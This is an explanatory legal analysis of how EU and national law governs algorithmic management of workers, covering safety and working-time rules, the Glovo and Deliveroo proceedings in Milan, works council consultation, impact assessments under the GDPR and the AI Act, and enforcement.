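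Low pay can itself damage health. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned under €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the French minimum wage. Over half said they had gone an entire day in the past year without being able to afford a proper meal. The figures do not show how much of this was due to the apps' pricing and how much to self-employed status, which leaves couriers without a minimum wage.

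### Safety law and undue pressure

The 1989 framework directive on health and safety (89/391/EEC) requires employers to protect workers in every aspect of their work. They must avoid risks where possible, assess those they cannot avoid and deal with them at the source. They must also adapt work to the individual, with a view to "alleviating monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate". That phrase can describe work paced by a scanner that counts down to the next item, as well as work on a 1980s assembly line.

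An employer's duty to protect workers' health includes psychosocial risks such as stress. If a rising target leads to sprains or exhaustion, the employer should first examine the target, and offering a stretching class is not enough. A fall in severe injuries does not excuse the employer from preventing minor ones. A related 1990 directive on work with screens forbids software that secretly checks the quantity or quality of someone's work.

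The 1989 directive's weakness is that it sets no maximum pace of work. An inspector who thinks 140 parcels an hour is too many has to show that this rate endangers the particular workers concerned, and the employer can respond with its own risk assessment.

Article 12 of the Platform Work Directive applies the same approach to digital labour platforms. A platform must evaluate the risks of accidents and of psychosocial and ergonomic harm from its automated systems, check whether its safeguards are adequate, and take preventive measures. It may not use these systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or otherwise endangers their physical or mental health.

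The directive does not define "undue pressure". An app that penalises couriers for taking more than nine minutes over a four-kilometre ride should be an easy case of it, because they would have to average about 27 km/h, including stops at traffic lights. It is harder to say whether a platform may give its fastest couriers first choice of shifts. The platform could call this a reward, but if the remaining shifts are too few to live on, couriers have little choice but to compete on speed.

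Article 12 of the Platform Work Directive does not protect self-employed couriers, even though they use the same app as employed couriers. Nor does it protect warehouse workers, who are covered only by the employer's general duty of prevention under the 1989 directive on health and safety at work, which does not expressly ban undue pressure.

### Hours, notice and minimum pay

The Working Time Directive gives Article 31(2) precise content:

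- an average working week of no more than 48 hours, including overtime;
- at least 11 hours of rest in a row each day;
- a further 24 hours of uninterrupted rest each week;
- a break in any working day longer than six hours;
- four weeks of paid leave a year.

The directive allows exceptions, and some countries let individual workers agree to work more than 48 hours. Scheduling software can help an employer comply, for example by blocking a 6 a.m. shift for someone who finished at 10 p.m. the night before. It can also produce unlawful rotas for hundreds of people if nobody enters the legal limits.

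If a worker's schedule is mostly unpredictable, the 2019 directive on transparent and predictable working conditions (2019/1152) lets the employer require work only during hours and days agreed in advance, and only with reasonable notice. The worker may refuse a shift that does not meet both conditions without adverse consequences. An app that lowers an employee's reliability score for such a refusal would appear to break this rule, even if no manager sees the score.

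EU law regulates pay less. The Minimum Wage Directive, which the CJEU partly annulled in 2025, does not set a wage level or require countries to have a statutory minimum wage. National minimum wages usually protect only employees, and per-task pay complies only if the total meets the minimum for the hours worked. For app-based work, the main dispute is whether waiting time counts as work.

The CJEU treats standby time as working time if the constraints on workers very significantly limit their freedom to use it for themselves (C-344/19, 2021). A courier who has to stay in a delivery zone and answer offers within seconds has a good argument that waiting is working time, and a stronger one than a courier who can ignore offers for an hour without consequences. Even if the waiting is working time, national law determines the pay for it.

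### The duty to measure: CCOO v Deutsche Bank

These limits have little effect if nobody knows how long people work. In *CCOO v Deutsche Bank* (C-55/18), a Spanish trade union asked a court to make the bank's Spanish subsidiary record its employees' daily hours. The bank's software recorded only full-day absences, such as holidays. Spanish courts had read national law as requiring records only of overtime, but it is hard to tell when overtime begins without a record of normal hours. According to a survey before the court, employers had not recorded 53.7% of overtime in Spain.

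In May 2019 the CJEU held that member states must require employers to set up an "objective, reliable and accessible" system for measuring each worker's daily working time. It based this on the working-time and safety directives, read in the light of Article 31(2). Witnesses and emails were not an adequate substitute, because workers may be afraid to testify against their employer. The Court also refused to let the cost of a system outweigh workers' health. States can adapt the details to a company's size or sector.

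Article 31 therefore requires some monitoring but also limits it. An employer needs to know when work starts and stops, which takes a few entries a day. It does not need to record keystrokes, screenshots or the seconds between two scans, and cannot use the ruling to justify doing so. The CJEU had already held in *Worten* (C-342/12) that records of working time are personal data, so the GDPR's necessity test applies to them. Employers who keep a detailed log are also tempted to set targets from it, which can cause the strain that Article 31(1) is meant to prevent.

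The ruling can help workers when software has already collected the data. A platform that records to the second when a courier logs in and out will struggle to argue that it cannot measure the courier's hours.

### Glovo and Deliveroo in Milan

The difference between logged-in time and paid time became central to criminal proceedings in Milan in 2026. In February, Foodinho, the company behind Glovo in Italy, came under judicial supervision for *caporalato*, the Italian crime of labour exploitation, according to Domani's *Glovo, i pm di Milano*. Deliveroo's Italian company came under the same supervision soon after. Under judicial supervision, a court appoints an administrator to work alongside management and correct the unlawful situation, without convicting the company.

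The case against Glovo rested mainly on low pay. Vinciguerra (2026) explains in *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l’algoritmo* that prosecutors considered the pay insufficient for the "free and dignified existence" that Article 36 of the Italian Constitution guarantees. They also objected to the riders' contracts and safety, and to the way the algorithm organised deliveries.

The algorithm became more important when Foodinho tried to end the supervision. The company offered to raise minimum pay from €2.50 to €3 per delivery and from €10 to €14 an hour, but it would count only an adjusted estimate of the time spent on deliveries, excluding the wait between orders. Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (2026) reports that prosecutors examined the earnings of about 26,000 riders in June and found that the formula covered some 855,000 hours, or 71.4% of the time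 riders had been logged in. This left out about 13 hours a month per rider.

At that rate, a guarantee of €14 per counted hour is worth €10 per hour logged in. Prosecutors also calculated that more than half the riders would fall short of €14, while Foodinho said practically all would reach it. The prosecutor, Paolo Storari, called the algorithm completely opaque and impossible for workers to check. The complaint was about how the company measured time and pay, regardless of whether the software was advanced or made decisions alone.

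Deliveroo reached an agreement with the same prosecutor in August. It promised to raise its minimum pay from €10 to €14 per hour of estimated active time, limit riders' hours and provide protective equipment, according to Sky TG24's *Rider, confermato primo accordo tra Deliveroo e la Procura di Milano* (2026). This guarantee also depends on an estimate, so riders will need to know how Deliveroo estimates active time to work out what they will earn for an hour on the app.

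Prosecutors also wanted Glovo to hire its riders as employees. In September the judge refused, holding that prosecutors could intervene to secure minimum pay but not to choose the form of contract, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Spazio alla contrattazione per tutelare le condizioni di lavoro* reports. The prosecutors appealed within days, according to Zazoom's *La procura di Milano fa appello al Riesame contro l'ordinanza del gip* (2026).

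A labour court in Turin went further in the case of a Glovo rider the company had dismissed the year before. Sky TG24's *Glovo, i rider vanno pagati anche durante attesa* (2026) reports that the court recognised him as a full-time, permanent employee with a right to pay for waiting time. If other courts follow, Glovo will have to pay riders like him for the hours its formula leaves out.

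## Informing, consulting and bargaining with workers

Prosecutors in Milan and a dismissed rider in Turin challenged Glovo's pay rules only after riders had worked under them. Consultation under Article 27 of the Charter and collective bargaining under Article 28 can give workers a say earlier. Workers cannot invoke Article 27 by itself against a private employer, so its practical effect depends on directives and national law.

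### From being told to having to agree

Suppose an employer wants to use software that sets each warehouse picker's target from scanner data. If the employer only has to inform the workers' representatives, it can switch the software on after explaining it to them. If it has to consult them, they can propose, for example, that a walk to the toilet should not count as idle time. The employer must discuss the proposal and answer it, but can still refuse. If it needs their agreement, it cannot switch the software on until the two sides agree or an arbitrator decides.

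Individual data rights cannot replace this process, because they concern one person's data and the system's design affects everyone. If Ana successfully contests her Saturday shift, the scheduling software gives it to Ben. Whether Saturdays should rotate or go first to people without children is a question for the whole workforce. Her rights also help mainly after the employer has bought the system. Atkinson and Collins point out that outside suppliers design much of this software, and that workers have no relationship with them and therefore no straightforward way to influence it.

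Few workers get even individual information about these systems. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC 2026) cites a Eurobarometer survey in which 18% of respondents said their employer had explained its digital technologies in detail. Only 12% had been given access to their own data, and 6% to the results of the automated analysis. Most respondents (77%) wanted workers' representatives involved in the design and use of workplace technology.

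### What EU law requires

Article 4 of Directive 2002/14/EC requires employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in the organisation of work or in contracts. The employer must provide the information early enough and in enough detail for the representatives to study the plan. They can then meet the relevant managers, give an opinion and receive a reasoned reply. The consultation must take place "with a view to reaching an agreement", so the employer must try to reach an agreement but is not obliged to conclude one.

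Each member state chooses whether these rules apply to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20. Employers can dispute whether a change is "substantial", for instance by arguing that a new rota program merely replaces a spreadsheet.

Article 13 of the Platform Work Directive makes that argument harder for digital labour platforms. They must consult workers' representatives on any decision likely to introduce an automated monitoring or decision-making system, or to change its use substantially. The representatives may choose an expert if they need help examining the plan. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs if they are proportionate. A platform that treats 2,000 couriers as self-employed might argue that it has too few workers to meet this threshold, so a dispute over employment status can also decide who pays for the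 expert.

Couriers who never meet need a way to organise before anyone can represent them. Article 20 of the Platform Work Directive therefore requires platforms to let people contact each other and their representatives privately and securely, through the app or by similarly effective means, and bars them from monitoring those contacts.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act is much weaker. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that the system will apply to them. The article doesn't require the employer to consult them, but existing duties to consult still apply. The EU has postponed this duty to inform, along with others, to 2 December 2027.

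### Germany: the works council can say no

German works councils have the strongest position of the three national models compared here. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

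In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser, because the employer could not see what they did there and so could not use the program to monitor them. The works council's right covers monitoring rather than the pace of work as such, though a council can make limits on the use of performance data a condition of its agreement.

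A works council's veto is of limited use if the council cannot assess the technology it is asked to approve. A policy brief by the research project INCODING describes two German works councils that were unable to analyse and shape the technology at their companies. One was at an industrial company whose software reordered production jobs, and the other was at a delivery service whose app matched drivers with orders. The delivery service's council said managers informally used the data to discipline workers, which management strongly denied. Since 2021, German law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI, so the council does not have to argue that it needs one.

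### France: judges suspend the software

The French Labour Code distinguishes between informing and consulting the works council (the *comité social et économique*). An employer must inform the council before using automated systems for personnel management, but must also consult it before deciding to introduce means of monitoring employees. A separate article requires consultation on new technologies, and recent disputes over AI have mostly depended on that article. The employer can proceed even if the council's opinion is negative, but a judge can suspend a tool if the employer skips the consultation.

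| Court and date | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, 14 February 2025 | Several AI applications in a pilot phase | Suspended |
| Créteil, 15 July 2025 | Generative AI at the publisher Infopro Digital | Suspended |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 | New version of a human resources chatbot at the broadcaster France Télévisions | No new consultation needed |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 | Generative AI platform for all France Télévisions staff | Suspended |
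| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 | Two programs for managing skills at the software company CS Group | Suspended |
| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant | No consultation needed |

The CS Group case is the closest to algorithmic management. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) describes a company with 2,241 employees that was replacing software in which staff recorded their skills and generated CVs. Management informed the works council but refused to consult it, arguing that the old program already used AI. The judge agreed that it did and found that the new programs' functions did not go substantially further.

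The company still lost, because it planned to use the new programs differently from the old software. Only two business units had used the old software, but management said adopting the new programs would be "inevitable". It also intended to use data from the programs in annual reviews and in assigning people to projects and training. An employer therefore cannot avoid consultation simply by showing that the technology is familiar.

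The judge ordered CS Group to open a consultation and to suspend the programs until it did so, with a penalty of €500 a day for each order it breached. The penalties run for at most 90 days, so the company risked no more than €90,000, or about €40 per employee. At Infopro Digital the penalty was €1,000 a day, and the company also had to pay each works council €5,000 in damages, according to the journalists' union SNJ. For most large companies, the suspension is probably a stronger incentive than the money.

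French judges disagree about how much evidence of an effect on workers they need before ordering consultation. The Paris judge in the France Télévisions case ordered consultation on the generative AI platform while accepting that its impact was "not precisely known". *Intelligence artificielle*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, criticises this as consultation on mere suspicion. About 800 employees had already used the platform for months, so there had been time to identify actual effects. But the company was better placed than the works council to collect evidence of them. If courts required the council to produce that evidence first, an employer could avoid consultation by not collecting any.

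Pilot projects raise a similar difficulty. Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French employment law journal, describes the first Nanterre case as a dispute over whether consultation should cover the trial itself or wait for its results. Waiting gives everyone better information, but a trial can gradually become the rollout. The court found that this had happened, because staff had been using some of the tools for several months. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that the ruling leaves unclear whether very limited tests require consultation.

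### Spain: a right to the parameters

Spain gives works councils a more specific right to information. Law 12/2021 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021) is best known for its rules on delivery riders, but its provision on algorithms applies in every sector. A company must tell its works council the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms or AI systems that affect decisions on working conditions, hiring or keeping a job, including profiling.

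In the warehouse, a Spanish works council could learn that the software counts scans per hour and ignores parcel weight. It could then argue that the target is unfair to people who handle heavy goods. The 2021 provision does not require the company to change the formula. Works councils also have an older right to give an opinion before an employer introduces systems for organising or monitoring work.

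The three models have complementary weaknesses. A German council can block a system even without understanding it. A Spanish council may understand the system but has no veto, and French law gives the council time and a reasoned answer but leaves the final decision to the employer.

### What a collective agreement can add

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and that unions should bargain over its introduction and design. Article 25 of the Platform Work Directive requires member states to encourage collective bargaining, including on algorithmic management. Article 28 lets member states allow collective agreements that depart from the directive's rules on safety and consultation, as long as the agreements respect the overall protection of platform workers.

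The food delivery company Just Eat signed such an agreement with Spain's two largest unions, CCOO and UGT, in December 2021. It built on the new Spanish law in three ways:

- A joint committee of company and union representatives receives information about the data that the system uses to organise work, such as contract types, hours and time preferences.
- The company must keep the system under human supervision.
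- The system may not use data such as sex or nationality that could lead to discrimination.

The agreement went beyond the right to receive information by creating a standing forum for discussing it and setting limits on the system itself. But it did not give the unions a veto over the algorithm or access to protected information such as source code.

Agreements can also require employers to consult workers' representatives earlier. At a large German telecommunications company, the works council negotiated an agreement that requires the company to consult it before buying new technology and to outline planned digital projects two years ahead. This gives the council a chance to ask for a different product, whereas after a purchase it may be able to change only the settings.

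Such agreements are rare. In France, only around 240 of nearly 285,000 company agreements signed between 2017 and 2024 mention AI. Unions need a credible threat of a strike to win concessions, so a booking system that penalises strikers, like Deliveroo's in Bologna, weakens the unions' bargaining position. Competition law also limits which self-employed people may bargain collectively.

### An experiment in three German firms

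In the OECD study *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) tested whether consultation can help both workers and employers. Workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system, whose design could be changed to affect productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which design to adopt.

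They agreed on a design that, in their judgement, preserved the firm's productivity gains and improved workers' jobs. This is evidence that some improvements for workers are possible without reducing the company's output. If a system has many settings, its designers' first choice is unlikely to be the only productive one.

The experiment is small, however, and Milanez calls for more participants, sectors and countries. The gains are those that participants expected from a simulation, rather than gains measured in a real workplace. The German setting also matters, because managers there know that a works council can block monitoring software, which gives them a reason to compromise. Managers who only have to consult workers may be less willing to compromise.

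Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion but is less controlled. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, cites Nordic research in which algorithmic management did less harm where workers had substantial influence. It also reports that 63% of firms in the OECD's employer survey said they consult workers, but that these firms mainly consulted managers. Managers who receive the software's reports may not notice how it affects the workers it measures.

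### Delay and the burden on small firms

Mondaq's article warns French employers that consultation may delay a rollout by one month, or two if the works council appoints an expert. German negotiations have no such limit. CMS adds that suspending a tool already in use also has a cost, which is hard to justify if the company can no longer take the council's opinion into account.

Smaller firms have fewer employees over whom to spread the cost of consultation. A consultation requiring €6,000 of meetings and advice would cost €10 per employee in a firm of 600 and €100 in a firm of 60. The thresholds in Directive 2002/14/EC exempt the smallest firms, and platforms with 250 or fewer workers don't have to pay for an expert. But a German works council can exist in a workplace with only five employees.

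If a software supplier released a new version every month and each one required a month of consultation, employers would never finish consulting. The Paris court avoided this result by requiring no new consultation on the improved chatbot, since it used the same technology and had no new functions likely to affect workers. Employers could abuse that exception by making large changes in small steps. For example, raising a picking target by 2% a month would increase it by about 27% in a year.

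Little evidence suggests that strong consultation rights stop employers from adopting the software. In the EU safety agency's survey, algorithmic management was more common in France and Germany than in the EU as a whole. That comparison does not measure delay, and other differences between countries could hide an effect. The OECD recommends consultation partly "to aid adoption", because workers who distrust a system can work around it. A month's delay is also less disruptive than withdrawing a system that 2,000 people already use.

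### Workplaces without representatives

Most of these rights depend on workers having representatives. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council, although those that do tend to be large. Without a works council, nobody can exercise the right to block monitoring software. In Spain, the right to know an algorithm's parameters likewise belongs to workers' representatives, not individual employees.

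Article 14 of the Platform Work Directive requires a platform without workers' representatives to tell its platform workers directly, in writing and in plain language, about decisions likely to introduce automated systems or substantially change their use. The article does not require the platform to ask for their views. The AI Act's duty to inform affected workers will also apply whether or not they have representatives.

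Health and safety law gives these workers a right to be consulted as well as informed. The 1989 framework directive requires employers to consult "workers and/or their representatives" on how new technology will affect health and safety, and sets no minimum number of employees. An employer with 12 warehouse workers and no works council must therefore discuss the health risks of a new scanner system with the workers themselves. The workers could object that the targets leave no time for breaks. The directive would not oblige the employer to discuss how the system affects their bonuses.

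## Assessing a system before use and enforcing the rules

EU law requires many organisations to carry out an impact assessment, a documented study of a system's risks to people, before using the system. Workers and employers need such a study to discuss those risks. The GDPR and the AI Act each require their own kind of assessment, and the Platform Work Directive adds further duties for digital labour platforms.

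### Who has to assess what

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when using personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The EU's data protection authorities give the systematic monitoring of employees as an example. The employer must describe the system and its purpose, explain why it needs the data, assess the risks and set out safeguards. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority normally has eight weeks to give advice.

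Under the GDPR, an employer has to ask for workers' views only "where appropriate", and does not have to show them the finished assessment. The Platform Work Directive is stricter. Article 8 treats all processing by a platform's automated monitoring or decision-making systems as high-risk, so the platform must always carry out an assessment. It must also seek the views of the people who work through it, and give the assessment to workers' representatives.

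The evaluation every two years under Article 10(1) then covers the system in use, including its effects on working conditions. A rating formula that looks harmless in its written design can still give parents fewer shifts, and only records of real decisions would show this.

| Assessment | Who must do it | When | Workers' role | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Any organisation whose data use is likely to create a high risk | Before use, with a review if the risk changes | Employer asks their views where appropriate | No general duty to share it |
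| Platform Work Directive, Article 8 | Digital labour platforms | Before use | Platform must ask their views | Workers' representatives |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(1) | Digital labour platforms | At least every two years | Representatives take part | Representatives, and workers and authorities on request |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Mainly public bodies and private providers of public services | Before use, with updates | No express duty to consult them | Market surveillance authority |

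Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers more than personal data. The deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use a high-risk system, whom the system may affect and what harm it could do. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This duty, like the Act's others for high-risk employment systems, starts in December 2027.

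Most private employers will not have to do this assessment. Article 27 binds only public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance. A private hospital that uses a high-risk system to allocate nurses' shifts would probably be covered, but a furniture warehouse with the same software would not, even though it has as much power over its staff.

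The warehouse gets some help from its supplier. Article 9 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and Article 13 requires them to pass on relevant information. But a supplier may not know whether a customer will use a performance score to choose people for training or for redundancy.

*ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier impact assessments examined one right or a group of related rights. Article 27 of the AI Act seems to require a review of every right a system might affect. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets deployers reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment, and requires the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, to write a questionnaire for them. A deployer that reuses its privacy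 analysis still has to assess the system's effects on other rights, such as collective bargaining.

### What the Fundamental Rights Agency found

Few organisations seem ready for such a review. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 38 interviews with suppliers, deployers and experts, focusing on asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The employment systems ranked applicants, tested candidates or recommended jobs. None of the suppliers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks.

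Those working on employment systems were also concerned about bias. None mentioned Article 15 of the Charter, which protects the right to engage in work and choose an occupation, although recruitment software helps decide who gets a job. They did not mention workers' rights to consultation and collective bargaining either.

Finding a problem did not always lead to action. One deployer's tests for bias by gender and age raised awareness but led to no new policy. One supplier said customers had not shown enough interest in fundamental rights to prompt internal guidelines.

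Testing for bias was also difficult because CVs rarely state ethnicity, so one supplier used nationality as a rough substitute. An expert described checking for hidden traces of gender by removing it from applicants' profiles and seeing whether software could still guess it. The Digital Omnibus on AI makes such tests easier, but deployers may use sensitive data only if no other data would work, and must delete it afterwards.

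FRA found that organisations relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard. In most cases it was unclear why they had chosen their safeguards or whether anyone had tested them. People sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. One person thought their system fell outside the category because it processed no personal data, but that is not the legal test. Such mistakes matter because suppliers classify their own systems, and can exclude a system from the high-risk rules if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". That exception does not cover systems that profile people, so a supplier could rarely use it for software that scores workers.

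The sample was small, and the AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply, so the interviews cannot show how most employers behave or what they will do once the law requires more. But the GDPR had required data protection assessments since 2018, and these organisations assessed data protection most. That suggests they respond to legal duties, and that private employers outside Article 27 will have little reason to assess anything beyond data protection.

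### Assessing a tool that flags suspected fraud

Suppose a private company employs 1,000 technicians who repair kitchen appliances. They drive to customers in their own cars and claim mileage. The company believes that 20 of them overclaim by about €1,500 a year each, or €30,000 in total. It wants to buy AI software that compares claims with job records and location data from the technicians' work phones. The company must carry out a data protection impact assessment, but Article 27 of the AI Act does not apply to it.

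*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) sets out a four-step method that the company could follow voluntarily. The company would identify the rights at stake, assess the impact on them, check the arrangements for managing that impact, and keep monitoring the system in use.

Location tracking affects private life and personal data (Articles 7 and 8), especially if a technician's phone keeps recording after work. A false accusation of fraud can harm the technician's dignity and health (Article 31). If it leads to dismissal, Articles 30 and 47 become relevant, and the technician's reputation may keep them out of other jobs (Article 15). Article 21 matters if the errors fall mainly on one group. The company can rely on its freedom to conduct a business and its right to property (Articles 16 and 17).

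The supplier promises that the tool detects 95% of fraud and wrongly flags only 3% of honest workers. For this workforce, that means:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Honest | 29 | 951 | 980 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

The tool classifies 97% of the technicians correctly, but 60% of those it flags are innocent. Honest technicians outnumber dishonest ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than the real fraud does. The tool is still far better than chance, since an auditor who picked 48 technicians at random would expect to find only one who had overclaimed.

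Much of the harm depends on what the company does with a flag. If it asks for receipts, an innocent technician may lose half an hour. If the software imposes a two-week unpaid suspension on everyone it flags, and each technician earns €600 a week, the 29 innocent technicians lose €34,800 in total, more than the fraud costs the company in a year. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably forbid such automatic suspensions.

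The average error rate can also hide discrimination. Suppose 15 of the 29 false alarms concern the 200 honest technicians over 55, who take more breaks on long drives. The other 14 concern the remaining 780 honest technicians. The false alarm rate is then 7.5% for the older group and 1.8% for the rest. The company would have to correct the tool or justify the difference.

Several safeguards could reduce the number of innocent people flagged:

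| Design | Guilty | Innocent | Share who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 19 | 29 | 40% |
| Stricter threshold, with 80% detection and 0.5% false alarms | 16 | 5 | 76% |
| Tool used only on the 200 technicians with the highest claims, including 18 of the 20 real cases | 17 | 5 | 77% |
| Original tool, then a check that confirms 90% of real cases and 10% of false ones | 17 | 3 | 85% |

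The extra check helps only if the reviewer has evidence the software did not use, such as garage invoices that record the car's total mileage. Limiting the tool to the 200 highest claims spares 800 people from location analysis, but the tool may make more mistakes in that group because honest people with high claims look more suspicious than average.

Combining the limit with the extra check would leave about 15 guilty people and one innocent person. The company would miss five guilty people, who cost it €7,500 a year. That seems a reasonable price for tracking far fewer technicians and wrongly accusing almost none. The company should still hear each technician's explanation before imposing any penalty.

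The company should not use the tool if a simpler measure would work about as well. Requiring a photo of the odometer with each claim might stop most overclaiming without tracking anyone. If so, the location analysis would fail the GDPR's necessity test. The company should also reject the tool if the supplier cannot show that it measured the error rates on comparable workers, or if nobody can tell a flagged technician which claims look wrong.

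Even a good assessment can go out of date. If technicians hear about the original tool and only five still overclaim, it will flag about five guilty people and 30 innocent ones. Its flags become less reliable as it deters more fraud. The company also cannot confirm the 95% detection rate by investigating flags alone, because it never sees the fraud that the tool missed. It would have to check a random sample of claims from technicians the tool did not flag.

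### Which authority does what

If the company skips the assessment and technicians complain, no single authority can deal with the whole problem.

| Authority | What it enforces | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | The GDPR and the data rules in Articles 7 to 11 of the Platform Work Directive | Order changes, ban processing, impose fines |
| Labour inspectorate | Health and safety, working hours and other labour law, depending on the country | Inspect workplaces and order employers to remove dangers |
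| Market surveillance authority | The AI Act | Demand documents, order corrections, take systems off the market, impose fines |
| Equality bodies and other rights bodies | Discrimination law and other fundamental rights rules | Support or investigate complaints, depending on the country, and obtain documents under Article 77 of the AI Act |

Article 77 could help an equality body investigate the false alarms among older technicians. The equality body could obtain the supplier's technical documents, including results of bias tests, and in some cases ask for technical testing of the system. The Digital Omnibus on AI requires the equality body to send its request to the market surveillance authority, which must get any missing documents from the supplier or the employer. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to approach the company directly. But it could not obtain a fundamental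 rights impact assessment, because this company does not have to write one.

If the supplier also developed the general-purpose AI model behind the tool, the AI Office supervises the supplier, while the national authority remains responsible for the employer. The national authority can ask the AI Office to act but may wait up to four months to hear whether it will.

Authorities' responsibilities also overlap. Data protection authorities enforce Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive "as far as data-protection matters are concerned", but that article also requires platforms to evaluate working conditions. If a platform's evaluation ignores exhaustion, the data protection authority and the labour inspectorate might each regard the problem as the other's responsibility. The directive requires authorities to cooperate and exchange information, but does not specify which authority leads.

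Two authorities may also want to fine the same conduct. Article 50 of the Charter protects people and companies from being tried or punished twice for the same offence. In *bpost* (C-117/20), the CJEU allowed parallel penalties if the two laws pursue different aims, the authorities coordinate, and the total is proportionate.

A more basic problem is the shortage of staff and expertise. FRA reported in 2024 that some data protection authorities were struggling to resource their work, partly because laws such as the AI Act gave them new tasks. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because of delays in setting up national AI authorities. Lewis and colleagues say that experience of testing products against fundamental rights is "extremely rare". Market surveillance comes from product safety, so an inspector who can test a lift may not know how to judge whether a rota discriminates.

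In their work on Ireland, Lewis and colleagues compare a single AI regulator with several specialised ones. A single regulator can concentrate scarce technical staff and gives companies one point of contact. Specialised regulators know their sectors better but are harder to coordinate. For employment systems, a single regulator would still need labour inspectors' knowledge of how people work.

### Fines

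The GDPR sets two maximum fines. Breaches such as Uber's, or using data without a legal basis, can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Skipping a data protection impact assessment can cost up to €10 million or 2%. The Platform Work Directive applies the higher maximum to breaches of its Articles 7 to 11. A platform that ignores its assessment duties in Article 8 therefore faces a maximum fine twice as high as an ordinary employer that skips an assessment.

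Under the AI Act, fines for banned practices, such as emotion recognition at work, can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. A deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26, for example by leaving a high-risk system without competent oversight, can be fined up to €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Article 27 of the Act, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, is not on the list of duties that carry the 3% fine. Member states therefore set the penalty for skipping the assessment, except where the AI Office is in charge, since it can fine breaches of any provision it enforces. Member states also decide how far authorities may fine public bodies, the main organisations that Article 27 binds, so a town council that skips the assessment might not be fined.

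### Complaints, retaliation and remedies

A worker can complain alone to a data protection authority, but Article 80 of the GDPR also lets a non-profit organisation complain on behalf of many people. A French human rights association did this for 171 Uber drivers. The organisation must have aims in the public interest and be active in data protection, so an employer might dispute whether a trade union qualifies.

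Member states may also let these organisations act without a mandate from anyone. In a 2022 case against Meta (C-319/20), the CJEU held that such an organisation does not have to identify a particular victim, so no worker has to reveal their name to the employer. Article 19 of the Platform Work Directive makes it easier for unions to act for platform workers, because it expressly covers workers' representatives without requiring them to be active in data protection.

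Workers who do give their names need protection from retaliation. Article 23 of the directive bars platforms from ending someone's contract for using their rights under it. If the person presents facts that suggest retaliation, the platform must normally prove that it had another reason. The GDPR has no such rule for workers who complain. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive can protect some of them, because it covers people who report breaches of data protection law at work. It suits a technician who reports the secret tracking of 1,000 colleagues better than one who disputes a single mileage claim.

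In *Coote* (C-185/97, 1998), a British employer had refused to give a former employee a reference after she brought a sex discrimination claim. The CJEU held that fear of such retaliation could deter people from going to court, so national law had to protect them from it to make their remedies effective. Article 47 of the Charter also requires a fair hearing within a reasonable time.

Under the GDPR, workers can complain to the data protection authority and sue the company at the same time (C-132/21). A court must fully review the authority's decision if the worker challenges it (C-26/22), but the authority does not have to impose a fine for every breach it finds (C-768/21). Workers who want compensation must prove that they suffered damage, although it does not have to be serious (C-300/21). The AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) but creates no right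 to compensation.

A technician dismissed over a false alarm cannot wait for a regulator to act. German employees, for example, normally have three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court, while the GDPR gives the employer a month to answer a request for personal data. The technician may therefore have to sue before finding out what the software recorded. German courts accept dismissal on strong suspicion alone, but only if objective facts make guilt highly probable and the employer has heard the employee first. If 60% of the software's alarms are false, an alarm by itself does not meet that standard.

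## Which workers are covered, and the proposal to cover all of them

The strictest EU rules on algorithmic management apply only to digital labour platforms, so people's rights depend on what kind of company uses the software as well as on what the software does. Suppose a rider for a food delivery app and a rider for a pizza chain that delivers its own pizzas use the same routing software. The Platform Work Directive protects the first rider but probably not the second, because the chain sells meals and organising deliveries is a minor part of its service.

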